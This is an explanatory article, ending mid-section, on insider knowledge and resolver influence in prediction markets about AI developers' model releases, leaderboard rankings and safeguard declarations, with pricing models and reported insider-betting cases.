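# Insider knowledge and resolver influence in markets on AI developers' safety decisions

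## Markets on AI developers' decisions and who knows the answer first

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out according to whether a stated event happens. Bets of this kind on who would become the next pope go back to at least 1503. Traders now also bet on when OpenAI will release its next model, whose model will rank first at the end of the year, and whether Anthropic will announce that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The Information reported that bets on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

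The answer to a market question about an AI developer's safety decisions often depends on a choice that the company makes in private, so some people know it before most traders do, and a few of them can change it. This makes these markets different from those on elections or hurricanes.

### Contracts, prices and rulings

These markets trade event contracts, which usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose YES shares sell for $0.20 in a contract on whether a developer will release a certain model by June 30. A buyer gains $0.80 per share if the model comes out in time and loses $0.20 if it does not. Someone who puts the chance at *p* expects to receive *p* dollars per YES share, so buying YES makes sense when *p* is above 0.20. When *p* is below 0.20, it makes sense to buy NO shares, at about $0.80. The price settles where demand for YES and NO shares balances,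 so people read a price of $0.20 as a probability of about 20%.

That reading is a rule of thumb. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that the price equals traders' average belief under certain assumptions about their attitude to risk and the spread of their opinions, and is often close to it otherwise. The rule is known to be less reliable for very cheap contracts. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 contracts on the exchange Kalshi and found that buyers of contracts costing ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, so a price of 5% on some alarming event is probably too high.

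Prediction markets set prices in two main ways. In an order book, traders post the prices at which they are willing to buy or sell, and a trade happens when somebody accepts. Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, both use order books. Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana, uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it by a fixed formula as people buy. On obscure questions, a trader using an order book may find nobody to trade with. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it will always trade, though whoever funds it may lose money.

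Somebody then has to decide what happened. This decision, called the resolution, determines who gets paid. Kalshi files rules for each contract with the CFTC, naming the sources it will rely on and the condition for a payout, and its own staff apply them. A trader can predict an event correctly and still miss the full payout because of the rules. In February 2026 Kalshi listed a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's Supreme Leader before March 1. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. Kalshi then applied a clause covering deaths and settled the contract at the last price before he died instead of at $1, and a proposed class action followed.

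Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA to decide how its markets resolve. Someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless someone else disputes it within a set period. If the dispute goes to a vote, people who have staked UMA's token cast secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins only if at least 65% of the staked tokens back it; otherwise, there is another round of voting. Stakers who abstain or vote with the minority lose part of their stake.

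UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never go to a vote. The best-known exception was a contract with more than $237 million of trading on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would appear in a suit. Many news outlets described his clothes at a NATO summit in June 2025 as a suit, but UMA's voters overturned an initial "Yes", reasoning that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. Critics pointed out that the penalty for voting against the majority encourages voters to side with the majority they expect, whether or not it is right, though nobody substantiated any manipulation.

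On Manifold, the person who wrote a question often resolves it. Manifold can also resolve questions itself, as with *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, which carries a notice that Manifold manages and resolves it.

### Releases and rankings

Questions about AI developers fall roughly into release dates, leaderboard rankings and safeguard declarations.

Polymarket's *Next xAI Model* is a market on how a new model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, first scores on a public leaderboard, so its rules have to define a release. A model qualifies if it is "publicly announced as being accessible to the general public", or if xAI opens it to the public and labels it explicitly on its official website. Labeling errors and placeholder text do not count if the public cannot use the model. Without that exclusion, anyone able to edit a page on xAI's website could have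 made a model count as released by adding a line of text.

Markets that resolve on a public ranking leave less room for dispute over the outcome. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* pays out on whichever company holds first place on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Under the rules of *Will Amazon have the best AI model*, one of the contracts in that group, the market resolves on the text leaderboard with the correction for writing style switched off, at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2026. The underlying score breaks a tie in rank, and alphabetical order breaks a tie in score, so Google would beat xAI if their scores were equal. If the site is down, the market stays open until it comes back. Such contracts can attract very little trading. The Amazon contract, which was still open, had drawn $812 of trading from 23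 traders.

### Safeguard declarations

A safeguard declaration is a developer's public statement that a model needs, or has been given, a higher level of protection. Developers make these declarations under their own safety policies, so a market on a declaration depends on how the developer words its policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, pairs capability thresholds with planned protections. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automated research, and Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two cases:

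- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
- it observes or expects AI progress at double the pace it would see without significant AI help, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Much of the betting uses terms from Anthropic's first policy, which set out "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these as the protections required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now uses the levels only to describe protections already in force. For future models, the new policy sets out the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

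OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this requirement whether or not the company plans to release the model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had been preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The terms that a betting question has to cite can therefore change while the question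 is open.

This caused trouble in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The company called the step precautionary and provisional. It could no longer rule out that the model passed the threshold, but it had not determined that it did. The answers to two Manifold questions depended on how to interpret that position.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had created Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. It was to resolve YES if "in my best judgment" such a model came out, with large weight on Anthropic's statements. He resolved it YES on May 23. Traders objected that stronger protections did not prove stronger capabilities, and the reply was that having to deploy the precautions is what makes a model ASL-3. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a public assertion "without hedging".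 Its creator was about to resolve YES too, but decided to hold off after a commenter quoted the same passage from Anthropic. The two question writers handled the same announcement in opposite ways, and neither was obviously unreasonable.

Later questions have been harder to resolve. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* resolves "As reported by Anthropic", and traders at one point gave even odds that this would happen before the first half of 2028. But Anthropic no longer defines future levels by number, so it may never report reaching ASL-4 in those terms. *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a similar problem because it uses the name of a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from before the rewrite. It had attracted three forecasters.

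The forecasting service FutureSearch tried to get around the renaming. Its question *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* is a forecast, not a market, and has a deadline of May 21, 2027. It resolves YES only if Anthropic formally states that a model crosses one of several next-tier thresholds, or activates equivalent safeguards. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. FutureSearch reads this as insufficient because the statement was about the company's overall progress and named no model. FutureSearch put the chance of a qualifying event at 78%. One of its reasons for doubt was that management might describe new protections as "policy updates" and never use the word "activation".

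In 2025 Anthropic activated protections without finding that the threshold had been passed. In 2026 it found that a threshold had been met but did not attribute this to any model. If a market question treats capability, protection and announcement as one event, the company decides how the bet resolves, perhaps without intending to.

### Who knows and who decides

The table lists people who, judging by their roles, could know an answer early or change it. Being listed does not mean that a person has traded.

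| Kind of question | Who may know early | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Staff and contractors who build, test or announce the model; outside testers; business partners preparing to offer it; officials whom the developer briefs | The developer's executives; staff whose work can hold up a launch; a government with power over the release |
| Leaderboard ranking | Staff who have tested an unreleased model; contractors and outside testers with access to it; partners or officials told of a coming launch; the site's operators | Any competing developer, by releasing or withholding a model; the site's operators, through the ranking method; users who vote |
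| Safeguard declaration | Safety staff and executives; contractors and outside testers who see the results; bankers and lawyers working on company filings; officials consulted about the risk | The executives who make the determination and choose its wording; the board, through changes to the policy |

The group that learns about safeguard declarations early is unusually well documented because Anthropic's policy specifies much of it. The company promises to share the full text of its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of danger, with at least 200 employees. All staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, also receive the report. In a full outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have about 30 days to publish their comments.

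There is a good reason to let hundreds of people read the full text, since it makes a danger hard to hide, but any of them could also place a bet. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed access, which had been open to all regular-clearance staff, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

The people with early knowledge of OpenAI's decisions are harder to count, but they also include people outside the company. When its models neared the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI worked with external experts on testing and safeguards, and it has promised to work with governments and safety institutes on deploying models like Astra.

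The weeks before Anthropic's November announcement illustrate what such people can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the private version of the August 2026 Risk Report and much other confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic had told the public that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR calculated from the private report's own figures that the factor was 1.97. Anyone with the full report could have made the same calculation months before METR's result appeared. Some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models remain unpublished.

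A stock market listing further widened the group of people who could know early. When Anthropic (2026) gave notice on October 26 that it had filed to go public, it named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the banks that would supply the prospectus. In an amended version of November 2, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold, and in the version of November 10 it reported that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The people who drafted the second amendment, probably outside lawyers and bankers as well as employees, could have known before November 10. But anyone who had read the public November 2 filing closely also had a strong hint eight days early, so a trader who acted early was not necessarily an insider.

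Someone who has seen the evidence may still not know the answer. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, even with the confidential figures in front of them. An employee who traded on those figures would have had a better estimate than the public but could still have lost, because a bet on a declaration depends on the company's determination. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

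The decision-makers also help set the definitions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The July 2026 revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not meet the research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic gave the substantive reason that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not suggest. The revision would still have changed the definition for a trader already holding YES shares on that threshold.

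Resolver influence is the power of a person or firm over whether, when or how a market resolves. Developers have it over markets on their own releases and declarations. A chief executive may have both resolver influence and inside knowledge, but some people have only one. Mowshowitz, for example, decided how his own Manifold question resolved without any inside knowledge of Anthropic. METR's reviewers had plenty of inside knowledge but no power over what Anthropic would declare.

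Knowing a launch date in advance affects a market's price differently from being able to set it. Someone who only knows that a launch will happen on Tuesday makes money by buying until the price reflects it, which moves the price toward the truth. Someone who can set the date might buy cheap shares in an unlikely day and then choose that day. Everyone who relied on the earlier price then loses, even if that price reflected the evidence well.

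## How one informed trader moves a price

Suppose an employee of an AI developer learns that the company will announce stronger safeguards next week. A contract on the announcement trades at $0.20, and she expects it to pay $1. Her employer, the platform and the law may all forbid the trade, but if she trades anyway, her orders move the price as anyone's would. How far the price moves and who pays her depend on how the market sets prices and who else is trading.

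### Buying from an automated market maker

Many automated market makers use a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, list Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. For a question with two answers, the price of a YES share is

e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

where q1 is the number of YES shares that traders hold, q2 is the number of NO shares, and b is a number that the operator chooses when opening the market. When q1 and q2 are equal, the price is $0.50. The larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price.

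If b = 1,000, traders hold about 1,386 more NO shares than YES shares at a price of $0.20, and about 2,944 more YES shares than NO shares at $0.95. To move the price from $0.20 to $0.95, the employee therefore has to buy about 4,331 YES shares. She pays $0.20 for the first and nearly $0.95 for the last. The shares cost her 1,000 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about $2,773, where 0.80 and 0.05 are the prices of a NO share before and after she buys. If the company makes the announcement in time, she collects $4,331 and makes a profit of about $1,558. If it doesn't, she loses the $2,773.

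Pushing the price further, from $0.95 to $0.99, would cost her another $1,609, tied up until the market resolved, and add only $41 to her profit.

Someone less certain should stop earlier, when the price reaches her estimate. An employee who has seen worrying test results but doesn't know what the executives will decide might put the chance at 60%. She would stop at $0.60, having spent $693. She would gain $1,099 if the announcement came and lose the $693 if it didn't, for an expected profit of about $382. If she has enough money and doesn't mind risk, the price at which she stops shows her estimate of the probability.

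How far a trader can move the price with a given budget depends heavily on b. Bossaerts and colleagues gave each trader in their market 1,000 points and set b at 150, so that traders could afford to move the price to their own estimates. At that setting, the move from 0.20 to 0.95 costs about 416 points. With b at 10,000, it would cost $27,726, and an employee with only $2,773 to spend could raise the price to about 0.39.

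Her profit in the original example comes partly from other traders and partly from the operator. If the market opened at $0.50, traders buying NO shares spent about $916 pushing the price down to $0.20, and they lose that money when the company makes its announcement. The remaining $642 or so of the employee's profit comes from the operator. In a market with two answers that opens at even odds, the formula limits the operator's loss to b × ln 2, or about $693 here, however much the traders know. An operator who badly wants to know the answer may be willing to pay that much for it.

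### Buying from other traders

In an order book, everything the employee gains before fees comes from other traders, because no operator has set money aside to pay the employee. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes how this works on Kalshi. When a YES share trades at $0.20, the buyer deposits 20 cents, the person on the other side deposits 80 cents, and the winner gets both deposits.

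She is also limited to the shares others offer. Suppose the order book has 500 YES shares for sale at $0.22, 500 at $0.30 and 500 at $0.45. She can buy all 1,500 for $485 and make a profit of $1,015 if she is right. If nobody posts another offer, her information will have moved the price less than she wanted.

The market's design seems to affect accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets using the logarithmic scoring rule made more accurate forecasts than order books, especially on questions with little activity. Some markets on AI developers have very little activity, such as Polymarket's Amazon contract, which had 23 traders. On such questions, a scoring rule probably makes it easier for both insiders and well-read outsiders to get their knowledge into the price.

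### Trading slowly to stay hidden

In 1985, the economist Albert Kyle worked out how an insider would avoid the attention drawn by buying every share on offer at once. His model has an insider who knows what an asset is worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the orders. The market maker cannot tell which orders come from the insider, but raises the price when buying outweighs selling because an insider may be behind it.

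The insider expects this and buys a little at a time, so that her orders blend in with the random ones. She buys more when there is more random trading. The price still comes to reflect her information, but gradually. In the example, the employee might buy a few hundred shares a day, and more when a rumor about the company brings in many other traders. Someone following the market would see the price drift upward over a week for no obvious reason.

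The pattern changes if several people have the same inside information. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) explains that these insiders have to race each other, because whoever waits will pay a higher price. They trade aggressively, so the price moves quickly and trading volume jumps. If even a handful of the 200 or more Anthropic employees entitled to read the full Risk Reports bet on what they had learned, the price might move quickly rather than drift.

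Samuel and colleagues also point out that a trade of a given size moves the price less when there is more uninformed trading. Bets on the 2024 US presidential election ran into the billions of dollars, so an insider's orders could have had little effect on the price. The same orders could move the price sharply in a market on an obscure official's speech. Markets on safeguard declarations are usually more like the market on the speech.

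Unlike Kyle's market maker, an automated market maker using the scoring rule treats all orders identically and does not infer who sent them, as Bossaerts and colleagues note. Moving the price from $0.20 to $0.95 costs the same in total whether it takes one purchase or fifty, so splitting the order does not save money by itself. It can still increase the employee's profit if other people trade in between. If a skeptic pushes the price back from $0.50 to $0.30, the employee can buy over that range again and earn a further $511 when the market resolves YES.

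There is some evidence that real traders behave as Kyle's model predicts. Bossaerts and colleagues studied a market on political and financial events that ran for a year and a half and paid out about £70,000 in prizes. They inferred each trader's belief from the price at which that trader last stopped buying or selling. They then looked for traders who, after the price drifted away from that point, traded to push it back. Kyle's insider would do this, but so would a trader who held firmly to a mistaken belief.

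The traders the researchers identified generally made prices better at separating questions that would resolve YES from those that would resolve NO, and their larger trades helped more. Large trades by everyone else made prices worse. The same result held in data from four earlier studies, in which scientists had bet on whether published experiments would replicate. Traders could have done this without inside information, by having better public information or analyzing it better. Their advantage didn't carry over reliably from one question to another. The trader who showed the pattern in the most markets, 64, did not show it in 42 others.

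### What it costs everyone else

Adverse selection is the loss that ordinary traders expect because some counterparties know more. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how a market maker would protect itself from this loss by posting one price to buy and a higher price to sell. The gap between the two prices is the spread.

Suppose the market maker puts the chance of an announcement at 20%. It believes that one trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and that the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. A buyer of YES might be an insider with good news, so a purchase is evidence that the announcement is coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 23.4% after a purchase and 17.0% after a sale. To break even, the market maker has to sell at $0.234 and buy at $0.170.

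If three traders in ten know the answer, the same calculation gives an ask of $0.317 and a bid of $0.119. The spread grows from about 6 cents to about 20, and traders with no inside information pay it too. An outsider who has read the company's safety policy closely and thinks the chance is 30% would have bought at $0.234. At $0.317 she stays out, so the price doesn't reflect her analysis.

When outsiders leave, insiders make up a larger share of the trading, which can drive out more outsiders. Bartlett and O'Hara summarize a 1991 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which a bookmaker stops taking bets, and the market shuts down, once enough customers have inside information. According to Samuel and colleagues, Kalshi and Polymarket warned in comments to the CFTC that uninformed participants widen their spreads or withdraw when they think insiders are taking advantage of them.

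Market makers have mostly not withdrawn from Kalshi, though. Bartlett and O'Hara analyzed 41.6 million trades there, comparing contracts on a single company or person with contracts on things like inflation or stock indexes, where few people could have decisive private knowledge. Trades moved prices more in the single-name markets, and the changes lasted, which suggests that the traders knew something. Spreads in those markets were only modestly wider, not much wider as theory predicts, although the researchers had usable quotes for only about 7% of the trades. Market makers earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract on the single-name markets, more than twice the 0.82 cents they earned on the others.

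Their explanation is that casual traders overpay. In the single-name markets, about 60% of the trades made by accepting a posted offer were purchases of YES, but only about 31% of trades were in markets that resolved YES. The people who posted the offers usually kept their side of the bet until the end, and they won on 63% of contracts. Bartlett and O'Hara express the condition for a market maker to stay as

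s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

where s is what the market maker earns from the spread on each contract, α is the share of trading that is informed, σ is how much an uninformed trader overpays and ℓ is the loss on an informed trade. A market maker who sells YES to the employee at $0.20 loses 80 cents when the announcement comes. If one share in twenty goes to someone like her, the average loss is 4 cents per share sold. With 1 cent of income from the spread, the other buyers have to overpay by about 3.2 cents each to make up the difference.

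Traders without inside information can overpay by enough to keep market makers profitable even when insiders are clearly active. Kalshi ran a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, and members of a fraternity reportedly traded on a tip from his stepson. Market makers still made a profit of $29,274.

A market on one AI developer's decision is a single-name market in this sense. Enthusiasts who are sure that the next model is imminent may well lose enough money on release dates to cover the insiders' profits. A contract on the exact wording of a safeguard determination could have the same insiders but far fewer enthusiasts to absorb the losses, so the reassuring results from Kalshi may not apply to it.

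Market makers could also withdraw their offers just as the employee's buying began to carry information. Bartlett and O'Hara found that lopsided trading in single-name markets predicted losses for market makers when prices were between 30 and 70 cents, so a firm that watched for such trading could pull out when it appeared.

Insiders can also discourage research. Samuel and colleagues cite a 1980 argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that trading profits pay people to gather information. An employee who overhears a decision has spent nothing to learn it. If she has already pushed the price to $0.95, an outsider who spends a weekend reading the company's stock market filings can gain at most 5 cents a share. An outsider who expects this to keep happening may stop reading the filings, even in the months before any insider knows the answer, when that research could give the earliest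 warning.

### A buyer who cannot be wrong

In Kyle's model, an insider makes the price more accurate. But Agastya and Holden (2003), in *Insider Trading, Informational Efficiency and Allocative Efficiency*, found conditions under which even an extremely small chance of a perfectly informed insider makes prices less informative.

In their model, one large buyer offers a price for a risky asset to many small owners. She has private information about its average value, which usually leaves some uncertainty about its actual value. But at least one possible signal would tell her the exact value. Agastya and Holden call a buyer with such a signal a "Boesky insider", after the convicted insider trader Ivan Boesky. The buyer is indifferent to risk, but the owners dislike it and can sell her the asset and put the money into a safe bond.

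If her price always revealed what she knew, her offer after getting the perfect signal would show the owners that the asset was now as safe as the bond. They would refuse to sell for less than its full value, so she would have to pay that.

Now suppose her signal is slightly different, so that some risk remains. If her price changes smoothly with the signal, she still offers almost the full average value. The owners would sell nearly everything, because they could shed the risk at almost no cost. In equilibrium they also can't sell less when her signal is better, so they would sell everything at all higher signals. But then she would have no reason to pay more for a better asset, and the owners could no longer infer what she knew from her price, which contradicts the starting assumption.

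Trade occurs in equilibrium only if the informed buyer offers the same price for a range of different signals. If the price can change only smoothly, she offers the same price for every signal, and it reveals nothing. Agastya and Holden show that under some conditions both the buyer and the owners do better this way than under a rule that makes her disclose her information before trading, because a fixed price spares the owners some uncertainty.

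The model's assumption that the informed trader knows the asset's final value fits event contracts unusually well. An employee who is certain that her company will make a declaration that satisfies the contract's rules knows that each YES share will pay exactly $1. Someone who learns about a merger still has to guess what the company's shares will be worth afterwards, unless the deal fixes a price.

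Other parts of the model fit prediction markets badly. No single buyer sets the price on Kalshi or Polymarket, and the people who sell to the employee don't start with a stock of risky shares they want to sell. Under the scoring rule, she can't buy without moving the price. The result disproves the claim that insiders always make prices more informative, but it is weak evidence that they make prices less informative in prediction markets.

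### Whose trades made Polymarket accurate

Kyle's model implies that a few well-informed traders can make a price accurate while most traders add noise. Roberto Gomez-Cram and three other economists tested this in 2026 using Polymarket's trading history from 2023 to 2025. The data covers 1.72 million accounts, $13.76 billion of trading and, according to the Jerusalem Post, 98,906 events.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test for separating skill from luck. For each account, the test kept the events, markets, prices, sizes and timing of its trades and randomized only whether it had bought or sold. All of an account's trades on one event switched direction together, because betting on Trump to win and Harris to lose is really one bet. This was repeated 10,000 times per account, and the real profit was compared with the random ones. An account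 counted as a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random profits were at least as high as its real profit.

They classified 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29% made money, but the researchers could not distinguish them from lucky gamblers, and about two thirds lost money. Some accounts that were only lucky will pass a 5% cutoff, so the researchers also classified accounts using one set of events and checked them on another. Of the accounts that looked skilled in the first set, 44% looked skilled in the second. In published studies of mutual fund managers, the equivalent figure is around 10%.

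The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. Together with a few market makers, these accounts took more than 30% of all gains on the platform. In his own article, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that prices come to reflect information mostly through this minority. The majority generate most of the trading volume, and their losses pay for the minority's profits.

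An account can pass the skill test without inside information, because the test looks only at whether it kept choosing the right side. Nechepurenko notes that a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly could pass, and so could someone trading on classified intelligence. The researchers themselves think that most of the skill is legitimate. Their seminar abstract, in IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), attributes the accuracy to traders who react when public news arrives, remove inconsistencies between related prices and bet against the crowd's mistakes across many subjects, rather than to the crowd or insiders. An insider's advantage is usually confined to one area.

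The method would probably miss the employee in any case. The main analysis covered only accounts that had traded on at least ten events, because one bet is not enough to separate skill from luck. It would exclude her if she opened an account, made a single large bet on her company's announcement and left. Even if the test were applied to her account, it could only classify a single winning bet as lucky.

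Gomez-Cram and his co-authors therefore used a separate rule to look for insiders. It flagged accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded at least $1,000, traded only on that event, made a profit of at least $1,000 and did nothing after the event resolved. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. Nechepurenko points out that it would also catch newcomers who placed one good bet during a big news story, or experienced traders who open a fresh account for each event to protect their privacy. Nobody has published a check of how many of the 1,950 had inside information.

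The direction of these accounts' trades strongly predicted how markets would resolve, but partly because an account had to make money to be flagged. A more informative result is that more trading by flagged accounts did not significantly reduce the error in prices. This supports the researchers' view that insiders were not the main reason for Polymarket's overall accuracy.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for AI developers, because sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of the trading volume in the data, and technology shared the rest with several other categories. Skilled outsiders have much less reason to study a contract with a few hundred dollars of trading than an election with billions of dollars at stake, and one employee could be the only person who knows anything about the smaller contract.

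## Known and suspected cases, and what trading records can show

Few accusations of insider betting on AI developers can be checked. Of the two best-documented cases, one led to a dismissal at OpenAI and the other to federal charges against a Google engineer. As of the latest reports, no court had ruled that either person traded on inside information, and neither had publicly admitted it. Most of the other evidence consists of patterns in Polymarket's trading records, which anyone can inspect because the platform settles trades on a public blockchain.

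### The OpenAI dismissal

Around the end of February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the company's internal investigation concluded that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI also reminded its staff that they may not use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

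This is an employer's finding, and no court has tested it. Gizmodo doesn't name the employee or the markets and gives no sums, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a product launch, a safety decision or something else, or whether they made money. The case is separate from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

### The Google "Year in Search" case

The most detailed allegations concern Google's search rankings. Polymarket ran contracts on who would appear in Google's annual "Year in Search" list, including one on the most-searched person of 2025 and another on who would make the top five, according to TradeInformer's *CFTC files $1.2 million Polymarket insider trading case against Google employee*. These were not safety markets, but as with markets on safeguard declarations, people inside the company could know the answer before it was public.

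On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a criminal complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint against him in the same court. The CFTC alleges that Spagnuolo twice used an internal Google tool to look up the expected rankings (Lofchie, *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts*). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that the tool carried a banner reading in part "Google Confidential" in red, and that he had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*).

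Prosecutors say that he traded shortly after looking at the data, through a Polymarket account called "AlphaRaccoon" that he had opened in May 2024. Between about October 15 and December 4, 2025, he allegedly risked $2,754,092 and profited by about $1.2 million. According to Gesmer's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*, the CFTC alleges that he traded at least 23 contracts with near-perfect accuracy.

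If nearly all the bets won, a $1.2 million profit on $2.75 million means he paid an average of about 70 cents a share. Much of the money must then have gone on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, perhaps NO shares on celebrities with little chance of making the list. The account also made at least one long-shot bet, buying shares at roughly 5 cents in the singer d4vd as the most-searched person of the year, according to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a blog post Dubach wrote before the charges.

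The criminal complaint charges Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. In the civil case, the CFTC wants him to give up the profits, pay restitution and penalties, and be banned from trading, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026). The CFTC's case rests on the claim that he misappropriated Google's information by using it in breach of a duty to the company.

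These are still allegations, as prosecutors noted in their announcement. His lawyers told the judge at a hearing that they were considering several defenses, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*, which by then called him a former Google engineer. On September 2 they moved to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's headline, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), sums up his position. A judge deciding such a motion normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a crime, so a ruling either way would not establish what he did.

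### Suspicious bets on model releases

AlphaRaccoon had attracted attention months before the charges. Dubach reports that the account made over $150,000 in November 2025 by correctly predicting when Google would launch its AI model Gemini 3.0. Haeju Jeong, a blockchain engineer, was the first to flag the account publicly and alleged that its owner had inside information from Google. But the case the CFTC announced was about the Year in Search list, and access to a tool with search data would not by itself reveal a model's launch date, so insider trading on Gemini remains a suspicion raised by outsiders.

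In a smaller episode in December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet over a week that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, according to The Information. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The Information reported that the accounts' owners might work at the companies concerned. That is possible, but the evidence is thin, because any release up to the deadline would have won the bet and a person who follows AI news closely could have guessed that one was near.

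The bets on OpenAI's web browser are harder to explain that way. They were identified by Unusual Whales, a financial data provider best known for its reports on stock trading by members of Congress. The company launched a tool in January 2026 that searches Polymarket for suspected insider bets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026). Wired used the company's data in its story about the dismissal. Gizmodo's summary describes 13 wallets with no earlier activity that together bet $309,486 on the browser's launch date, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Their owners had opened all 13 within 40 hours of the public unveiling.

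Few people with only a casual interest in browsers would open a new account to stake that much on a launch date. Still, the 13 wallets might belong to one person, and the date might have leaked to people outside OpenAI. It would also help to know how many new wallets bet heavily on the wrong date, because 13 winners would be less surprising if many others lost.

Across all OpenAI-related markets, Unusual Whales flagged 60 wallets holding 77 positions, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Gizmodo reports no link between any of these wallets and the employee OpenAI fired.

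Dubach describes a similar finding from Compound AI, whose AI agents search a database of Polymarket trades. The agents found accounts that were "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates for models and products", at least one of which traded only on OpenAI. An insider would probably specialize in this way, but so would an enthusiast who follows only one company.

Well-timed trading can also follow a public leak. On March 26, 2026, a data leak exposed an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos, and the company confirmed that it was testing the model with early users. Struct, a site that displays market data, lists a contract on whether Anthropic would release the model to the general public by a given date, with about $299,000 of trading from 1,282 traders. A bet on a release placed soon after the leak would look the same whether it came from an early tester or from someone who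 had read the news.

None of these cases concerns a safeguard declaration, and none took place on Manifold. This is weak evidence that nobody has used inside information in such markets, because the tools built by Unusual Whales and Compound AI search Polymarket, where people bet real money. An Anthropic employee who bet Manifold's play money on an ASL announcement would make no profit that might interest a prosecutor, but the bet could still breach the employee's duty of confidentiality and move a price that other people were using as a forecast.

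### What the public record of a wallet contains

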